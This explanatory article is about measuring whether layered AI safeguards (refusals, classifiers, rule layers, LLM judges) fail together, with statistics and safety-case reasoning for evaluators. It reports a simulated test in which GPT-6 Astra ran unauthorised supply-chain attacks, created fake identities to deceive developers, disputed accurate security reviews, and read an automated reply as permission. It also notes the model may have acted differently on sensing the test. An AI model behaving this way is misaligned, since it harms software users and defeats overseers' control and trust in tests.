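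This comparison treats a reading as a replacement for the model's refusals, but a stack uses both. The reading that caught 44% of all harmful requests caught only 18% of those the model answered. If the weaker reading's catches were independent of the refusals, it would catch 23% of the answered requests and so add more to the stack.

The errors probably aren't fully independent, though. The weaker reading also tended to give a harmful request a lower score if the model had answered it. This link mostly disappeared when Mishra and colleagues compared only requests that the other models had refused equally often. Among such requests, the reading is therefore close to independent of the model's decision, but it still tends to miss the requests that most models have trouble recognising as harmful.

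## How much independence a test can show

A test for joint failures has to record both the filter's verdict on each case and how the model responds when nothing blocks the request. If the filter stops a request before the model responds, the developer can't tell whether the model would have refused. It is better to have the filter score every case without blocking any.

### A test with the filter switched off

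In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated security test of GPT-6 Astra. It watched for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block this activity, so the result covers only one layer, the model itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

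With the classifiers on, the share of runs that end in an attack would be 29.2% multiplied by the share of those attacks that the classifiers miss. That would be about 1.5% of runs if they miss 5% of the attacks, and 14.6% if they miss half. We can't tell from the test which is closer. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't show what share of attacks they catch.

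The classifiers' miss rate on another set of attacks wouldn't show how often they would miss Astra's either. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and a classifier may miss these more often than the attacks in its own test set. OpenAI could apply the classifiers to the recorded runs to see which attacks they flag and when. It would also need runs with the classifiers on, because a blocked agent may try another method.

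The test also had no human layer. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and where a person might have refused, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

OpenAI says that AISI disabled the classifiers in an earlier test "to measure underlying capability". A test with every safeguard on measures the stack's overall miss rate but doesn't show which layer blocked a request, so a developer also needs tests with some safeguards off.

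AISI's next major cyber test also left layers out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to incidents. The result shows that the automated protection wasn't enough by itself, but not how often a model would get past its own refusals, OpenAI's classifiers and a security team together.

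### Who decides what counts as a miss

Even when a test records the results of both layers, the count of joint failures depends on the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as their grader, and when they gave it the same prompt twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of pairs.

This grader was itself trained to refuse, and it refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader judged 167 of those harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted every ungraded answer as harmless, the measured success rate of the recombining attack would have fallen by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences. Counting answers this way distorts the measurement of joint failures most, because the answers that a safety-trained grader refuses to grade are often the harmful ones that got past both the filter and the model.

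In the study of filters for agent actions, Yang also found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch or a miss. Yang had requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules, so the change of model could explain part of any difference in results between the collections. A developer can avoid this confusion by logging the model version with every verdict.

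### Finding no correlation

Yang found no statistically significant correlation between the rule layer's misses and those of any of the four LLM judges. This does not show that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. A significance test assumes independence and rejects it only if the data are very unlikely under that assumption. With few joint misses, the test will usually fail to reject independence even if the layers are strongly correlated.

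The data on the rule layer and GPT-5.5 can show little about whether their misses are independent. With referrals counted as catches, the rule layer missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions, GPT-5.5 missed eight, and both missed two. If the misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about one. The odds ratio, a common measure of association, compares the odds that one layer misses an action when the other has missed it with the odds when the other has caught it. It is 1 if the misses are independent, and here it is 2.19. With each layer's total misses unchanged, it would have been about 0.9 if one fewer action had got past both layers, and 4 if one more had.

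To show near-independence, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a range of values that would count as close enough to independence, then checks whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. Yang set the range for the odds ratio at 0.5 to 2 and registered it before collecting new verdicts from the Claude judges.

None of the four pairs passed. The study was too small for three of them to pass, because their 90% intervals for the odds ratio would have been too wide even if the ratio had been exactly 1. One of these pairs, the rule layer and GPT-5.5, had an interval from 0.31 to 10.02. The fourth pair, the rule layer and Claude Sonnet, had an interval from 0.36 to 1.35. It passed when referrals counted as misses, but not after Yang corrected for having tested four pairs.

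Yang had also registered a looser test, which required phi to be between −0.3 and 0.3. All four pairs passed it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, a pair of judges whose errors are clearly correlated, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had registered the pairs of judges as a control to check whether the test could pass correlated pairs, and discarded the test because this pair passed.

The counts show why the limit on phi was too loose. Sonnet missed 95 actions and GPT-5.5 missed eight. Five of those actions were missed by both, whereas 1.4 would be expected if the misses were independent. Phi, the correlation between their misses, is only 0.15 because the two miss rates are so different. Even if Sonnet had missed all eight, phi would have been 0.27 and the pair would still have passed.

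Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but didn't establish independence. The registration wasn't fully blind, since Yang had already analysed an earlier set of verdicts and knew that one odds ratio fell outside the chosen range. Yang kept that range anyway, which makes the negative result more credible.

### Difficulty or a shared flaw

When a test finds a correlation, the developer will want to know the cause. If both layers miss a request because it is hard for any system to judge, replacing the filter may not help. If the layers share a flaw, such as a gap in their training examples, a filter without that flaw could catch requests that both now miss.

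As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the recombining attack three times against Vicuna with no defences, using different random choices each time, and correlated the lists of harmful requests on which it succeeded. The three correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 and averaged 0.62. No pair of defences had a correlation more than 0.026 above that average. A correlation of about 0.6 between two defences is therefore not by itself strong evidence that they share a flaw, because the attack produced a similar correlation when there were no defences.

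This means that the experiment couldn't show that the defences' overlap came from anything specific to that pair. The defences still aren't independent, because 0.62 is far from zero. The baseline also needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, which no pair of defences exceeded. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded, but the estimates varied too much to draw any conclusion.

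Both studies also estimated how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded against the bare model. Controlling for this cut the average correlation among the defences on Vicuna, excluding the guard model, from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Yang measured how difficult an action was for two judges by the share of other layers that missed it.

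| Study | Setting and method | Share due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Vicuna, recombining attack, controlling for success against the bare model | 71% |
| | The same data, using a fitted model of difficulty | 83% |
| | Vicuna, rewriting attack | 48% |
| | Llama 2, recombining attack | 34% |
| Yang | Difficulty measured by the other two judges | 53.9% or 61.8% |
| | Difficulty measured by the other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% or 48.1% |

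(Yang's higher figure in each row counts referrals as misses.)

The estimates vary because nobody can observe difficulty directly. Adding the rule layer to Yang's measure lowered the estimate because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Using only judges can make the estimate too high. If all four judges had learned the same mistaken idea of danger, they would miss the same actions, and Yang's method would count those actions as difficult, so a high share due to difficulty doesn't rule out a shared flaw. A poor measure of difficulty also leaves some of difficulty's effect unexplained, so a low share doesn't prove that the judges have a flaw in common.

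An experiment that changes one possible cause and holds the rest fixed is more informative. Karne changed only how bluntly each request was worded. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest training the protected model to refuse more robustly without changing the defences around it. If the defences fail together because they all depend on the same weak model, their failures should then become less correlated.

### How many harmful requests

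Developers can avoid the question of causes by measuring the joint miss rate directly. For a good stack, this takes a lot of cases. Suppose the true joint miss rate is $q$ and a test of $n$ harmful requests finds no joint failure. The probability of that result is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}.$$

If the joint miss rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no joint failures in $n$ harmful requests falls to 5% when $nq$ is about 3. A test with no joint failures therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate at about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 requests. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful requests would both miss 0.01% if they failed independently. To rule out rates above that, a developer needs to test about 30,000 harmful requests and see no joint failures. With one joint failure, the developer would need about 47,000.

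Even independent layers would probably fail this test. If their joint miss rate is exactly 0.01%, we would expect three joint failures in 30,000 requests, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. Yang's equivalence test would be no easier to pass. If each layer misses 1% of harmful requests, the usual approximation implies that the test needs nearly 60,000 such requests before the 90% interval for the odds ratio could fit within a factor of 2, even if the observed ratio were exactly 1.

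Small tests can still rule out the worst case. In one of Yang's collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rule layer and a judge. The upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 2.3%, well below the rule layer's own miss rate of 6.2%, so the misses can't overlap completely unless the judge rarely misses anything. But if a judge independently missed 10% of the actions, we would expect fewer than one joint miss, so finding none can't distinguish independence from a moderate correlation.

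The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the traffic the developer cares about. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 requests do not count as 30,000 independent cases. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of seven defences let through none of 300 attacks, but these were three attacks on each of 100 requests. They describe the result as no successful attack found within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". An attacker with a better method or more time might succeed, and no number of failed attacks by a weaker attacker would rule that out.

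Only harmful requests that the model answers can become joint failures, so a developer can save effort by checking the filter on those alone. If the model answers 1% of harmful requests, 30,000 requests yield about 300 answered ones. Collecting 300 from known jailbreaks would be quicker, but the filter may miss those at a different rate than it misses jailbreaks that ordinary users find.

### What holds without independence

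Whatever the correlation between the two layers, their joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's miss rate on the same requests, because a request that gets past both must get past the better one. Yang's results for the rule layer and Claude Opus, with referrals counted as catches, show how loose this upper bound is.

| Basis of the claim | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ceiling set by the better layer | At most 10.5% |
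| Seven joint misses in 560 actions, 95% upper limit | At most about 2.3% |
| Multiplication, assuming independence | 1.4% |

The middle row doesn't assume independence either, because it comes from counting joint misses. For this pair, assuming independence gains the developer less than one percentage point over what the test shows directly. The gain looks much larger for very accurate layers, but a test of this size can't support the assumption for them.

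The ceiling applies when the requests are fixed and no layer changes what the others read. An attacker who searches against the whole stack can exceed the rate measured for its best layer, as happened with the six defences around Llama 2. This is because the search against that layer may have missed attacks that a later search found.

### The beta factor

Engineers who build redundant equipment rarely know the correlation between its failures, so they often make an allowance for common causes. The usual allowance is the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause "takes the other channels too". If each of two layers has a miss rate of $p$, and a share $\beta$ of each layer's misses comes from causes that defeat both, then

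$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With miss rates of 1% and a beta of 0.1, the joint miss rate is about 0.11%, of which 0.1% comes from common causes and 0.008% from independent failures. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the layers were independent, gives 0.01%, about a tenth of that. A third layer with the same exposure to the common causes would only bring the rate down to about 0.10%. With a beta of 0.1, redundancy can reduce failures at most tenfold, however good the layers are.

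IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist for estimating beta for hardware. Engineers score a design on matters such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, and the score gives a beta of between 0.5% and 10%. Fitting the same formula to Yang's results for Claude Haiku and Claude Opus gives a beta of about 46%. These two models from one company are much more exposed to common causes of failure than duplicated hardware is by the standard's estimates.

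The standard has a different rule for design mistakes, which are closer to a filter's errors. It grades components on four levels according to how well their development guards against such mistakes. Two sufficiently independent components at the same level can together count as one level higher, but adding more components can't raise the level again. Each higher level cuts the permitted probability of failure on demand roughly tenfold, so two components that each fail 1% of the time would be treated as failing together about 0.1% of the time, not 0.01%.

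Nuclear regulators are also cautious about assuming independence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally doesn't accept claims that common causes will defeat a redundant system less than once in 100,000 demands. If two channels each failed once in 1,000 demands, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands, but the operator could generally claim only once in 100,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks designers of digital protection systems to assume that a shared software fault has disabled the system, and to show that the plant can cope by other means.

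These limits are conventions based on judgement, not measurements of the correlation in any particular system. A beta of 0.1 would be too optimistic for Yang's pairs of judges and possibly too pessimistic for the rule layer and a judge. But the limits put the burden of proof on whoever claims the failures are independent, which seems right for a filter and a model trained to refuse.

### Safety cases

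Developers in those industries usually present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models and argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts applying safeguards as part of development, so a safety case can cover the filter as well as the model.

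These definitions require an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can support the argument with a measured joint miss rate without proving independence. They also require the argument to be specific to a context, which matters because a joint miss rate applies only to a particular population of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting which attacker was used alongside any estimate of how differently the layers fail, and treating an estimate from a weak attacker as the most optimistic case.

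In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI requires Astra's safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out serious cyberattacks with the model, and to deal with unauthorised actions the model takes on its own. A safety case would need separate evidence for each requirement, because refusals and classifiers may fail together at different rates on a user's disguised request and on an attack the agent starts itself.

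For the second kind of harm, an estimate can start from AISI's simulation, in which Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs. If a safety case had to show that fewer than 1% of those runs would end in a completed attack, the classifiers would have to catch at least 96.6% of Astra's attacks. Supporting this at 95% confidence would take about 300 runs, around 88 of them containing an attack, and the classifiers would have to catch every attack.

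That would still be evidence about only one simulation. AISI's main reservation about its own result is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".
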